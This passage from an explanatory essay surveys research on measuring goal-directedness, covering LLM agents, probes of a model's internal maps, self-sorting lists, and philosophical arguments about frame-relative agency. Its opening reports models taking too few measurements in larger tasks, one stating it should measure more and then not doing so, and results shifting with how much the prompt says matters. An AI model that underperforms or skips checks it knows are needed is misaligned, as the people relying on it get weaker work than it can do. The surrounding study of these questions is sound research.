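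Every model took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each. Two of the readings were 10.17 and 10.29 cm, a difference much smaller than the typical error of about 1 cm. The model wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then went ahead without doing so. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to fully using their abilities. In a test with Gemini 2.0 Flash, telling the model to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter worsened them.

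The models ranked in a fairly similar order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the models as well as the tasks. But the score is relative to the goal in the instructions. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, so a model that stops measuring early could be pursuing the goal of brevity quite well. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the method is of more lasting interest than the scores.

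A model can also fail because it represents its situation incorrectly. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests for this in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model, as it moves through grids towards a goal square. The researchers trained a small network, called a probe, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The probe identified around 70% of the squares correctly. It usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it was worse at locating walls.

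The researchers then checked the model's moves against the reconstructed map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map. The researchers conclude that many of the failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is reasonable, but some wrong moves would be right on an inaccurate map by chance. The model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the map, which suggests that the probe misread part of the model's representation.

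To test whether the model used this internal information, the researchers replaced some of its activity with activity from a grid where the model or the goal was somewhere else. This changed the model's moves only when they replaced activity in every layer at once and at certain points in the text. So the evidence that the model uses the map to choose its moves is weaker than the evidence that a probe can reconstruct a map.

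A smaller complication is that a useless key distracted this model. It picked up the key in 17% of runs where no door needed it, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, its behaviour reflected both the goal in its instructions and an association from training, and a score for either alone would leave part of that behaviour unexplained.

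### Numbers that sort themselves

Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, looked for signs of goals in much simpler programs. Levin is the biologist behind the experiments on two-headed flatworms, and morphogenesis is the process by which a body takes shape. Sorting algorithms are short procedures for putting a list in order. Normally, one program with access to the whole list moves the numbers. Zhang and colleagues instead made each number a "cell" that follows its own rule. In the simplest version, a cell swaps places with its left neighbour if that neighbour is larger, or with its right neighbour if that one is smaller.

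Zhang and colleagues also report behaviors that nobody had written into the rules. They "froze" some cells so that the cells did not always move when the rule required it, and the self-sorting lists coped with this damage better than the traditional programs did. Some lists became less ordered before becoming more ordered, which the researchers call delayed gratification and describe as a way of getting around a defect. When they mixed cells that followed two different algorithms, cells of the same type tended to cluster.

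They use "goal" in a minimal sense borrowed from cybernetics, and in that sense the list does have the goal of being in order. But it isn't very surprising that simple rules sort the list. Each swap of two neighbours in the wrong order reduces the number of out-of-order pairs by exactly one, so a list with no damaged cells must end up sorted.

Delayed gratification depends partly on how one measures progress. Zhang and colleagues count the cells that are smaller than their left neighbour. Someone else could count every pair of cells in the wrong order, including pairs not next to each other. Here are four undamaged cells as they sort themselves.

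| List | Neighbours in the wrong order | All pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 3 4 1 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 1 4 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 3 4 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 3 2 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 2 3 4 | 0 | 0 |

The list gets worse before it gets better by the first count, but it improves at every step by the second. No damaged cell is in the way, and no cell gives anything up. A temporary loss of order is therefore weak evidence of delayed gratification on its own. The evidence would be stronger if such losses became more common when a damaged cell was in the way, and if this held for more than one measure of order.

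The clustering is more interesting, because the rules do not mention types of cell. But if the numbers are all different, their values determine the final order, so any clustering unrelated to the values must disappear by the time the list is sorted. The clustering may occur because cells following different algorithms move at different speeds, so that one type temporarily collects in part of the list. Someone could test whether clustering is a goal in the cybernetic sense by separating the clusters halfway through and seeing whether the cells gather again.

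The meaning of "unprogrammed" is also unclear here. The programmers did not foresee the clustering, but their rules, the starting order and the timing of the moves produced it. Whether it surprises us depends on how much of this we have worked out. The other measures also give little reason to call the list an agent. "Swap with a larger left neighbour" is about as short as "put the list in order", so the list is a borderline case for Orseau and colleagues, like the thermostat. If the command to swap began to affect a different pair of cells, the cells would keep following the same rule, so they would fail Kenton and colleagues' test.

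### How far ahead does the system look?

Supporters of neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle have proposed a different scale. According to this principle, a self-organising system behaves as if it had a model of what causes its sensations and acted to keep those sensations unsurprising. The proposal grades goal-directedness by the model's "temporal thickness", which is how far into the past or future the system can make inferences. The proposal builds on Mayr's attempt to separate several meanings of teleology.

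A thermostat would rank near the bottom of this scale because it responds only to the present temperature. A cat that runs to where a mouse will be a second later would rank higher, and a person saving for retirement higher still. The scale resembles the orders of prediction in the 1943 paper, but those depended on how many paths an animal had to predict, not on how far ahead it looked.

The scale explains quite well why planning seems to make something more purposeful. But looking far ahead is different from persisting in the face of obstacles. A person may plan for the next 30 years and give up at the first difficulty, while a bacterium that looks only a few seconds ahead keeps turning back towards food. It is also hard to compare a chess program that looks 20 moves ahead with a cat that looks one second ahead. The principle holds only that a system behaves *as if* it had a model, so the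 result is relative to the model a scientist attributes to it.

### Does relativity make goals unreal?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that every measurement of agency is relative to a reference frame. They divide Barandiaran and colleagues' definition of agency into four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to that goal. They argue that someone has to make a choice before applying each condition.

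A person using a stick can be treated as a system that includes the stick or one that doesn't. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causes a model includes. Whether it has a goal depends on a rule for excluding silly goals, since even a broken thermostat that always sends the same signal could be said to have the goal of sending it. Whether it adapts depends on what counts as a change. A thermostat changes its output when the room gets colder, but the rule it follows stays the same, which is why Perry refused to attribute purpose to it.

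Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and do not yet define frames mathematically. They argue persuasively that somebody has to make these choices, but less persuasively that the choices are arbitrary, because one boundary can be better than another. A bacterium's membrane, for example, separates what the bacterium rebuilds from what it does not, regardless of who observes it. The existence of other possible boundaries does not refute Barandiaran and colleagues' argument that some individuals need no observer to pick them out.

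Velocity is a useful comparison. If a train travels at 30 metres per second and a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second, the passenger's velocity is 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the track. Neither answer is uniquely correct, but that doesn't make velocity unreal or a matter of opinion. Each frame has only one right answer, and we can convert between these two frames by adding or subtracting 30. At ordinary speeds, the difference between two passengers' velocities is also the same in both frames.

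Measures of agency have the first of these features. Given a list of devices and goals and a probability for each one, Orseau and colleagues' method gives only one answer. Some changes of frame also have a conversion rule. In the grid example with the random device, the moves favour the agent by 38 to 1. An observer who began with even odds should now be 97% sure that the thing is an agent, while one who began at 99 to 1 against should be 28% sure. They agree about how strong the evidence is and can calculate how their different starting odds led to different conclusions.

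Adding the four devices that each favour one direction is different because it also changes the strength of the evidence. There is no general rule for converting between all the possible lists of devices, let alone between Orseau and colleagues' lists and Kenton and colleagues' causal variables. The comparison with velocity is therefore incomplete. It shows that goals aren't unreal just because they are relative to a frame, but it doesn't show that anyone has found the right frames.

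Some facts are the same in every frame, though people who choose different boundaries or goals may describe them differently. For example, the torpedo turns if somebody moves the ship, and the rock does nothing if somebody widens the pipe.

### Having a goal and being predictable by one

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because scores for it show only how well a formal model fits a system. They also ask how finely to describe the goal. A mouse that runs to some cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese or just something to eat, and it may want to eat it now or keep it for later.

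Some of these descriptions are easy to separate by experiment. If the mouse goes just as eagerly to a piece of bread, it probably doesn't want only cheese. But there will always be finer descriptions that no one has tested, and for some of them there may be no answer. This makes goals vague but not imaginary, just as some people are clearly bald even though "bald" is a vague word.

In their example, two mice compete for the same cheese, and each can see what the other does. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the answer depends on what the first mouse thinks the second will do. In practice, calculating the best strategy quickly becomes unmanageable as the number of possible decisions grows, so we can't say how close either mouse came to it. But Rajcic and Søgaard agree that failing to measure something does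 not show that it is absent.

Rajcic and Søgaard also tried to identify networks' goals from their weights. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks that involved classifying different sets of points. They then used another program to predict from a network's weights which task it had learned, but its predictions were no better than chance. They infer that networks do not encode goals directly, since very different weights can serve the same goal. However, the weights determine how a network classifies every point, so testing each network on some points from both tasks would probably reveal which one it had learned. The result is therefore better evidence that raw weights are hard to interpret than that they lack information about the goal.

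Their criticism applies most clearly to measures based on a fixed record of behaviour. For example, no measure based only on the CoinRun training levels could have shown whether the agent was after the coin or the end of the level. MacDermott and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest that a true goal should still predict behaviour when conditions change.

Suppose a table lists the move a chess program would make in every position it could meet. The program and the table play identically, so a measure based on their games must give them the same score. If the rules change so that pawns can move backwards, a program that plans using a description of the rules can use the new description, while the table will still give the old moves. Kenton and colleagues' test would detect this difference, which ordinary games do not reveal.

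Dennett's supporters can accept this result, because the program's moves can be predicted from the goal of winning in more situations than the table's can. On their view, to have a goal is simply to behave in ways that can be predicted from it across a wide enough range of situations. Jonas would reply that neither the program nor the table has any need to win. Another experiment on their moves would not settle this disagreement, because both sides would expect the same moves.
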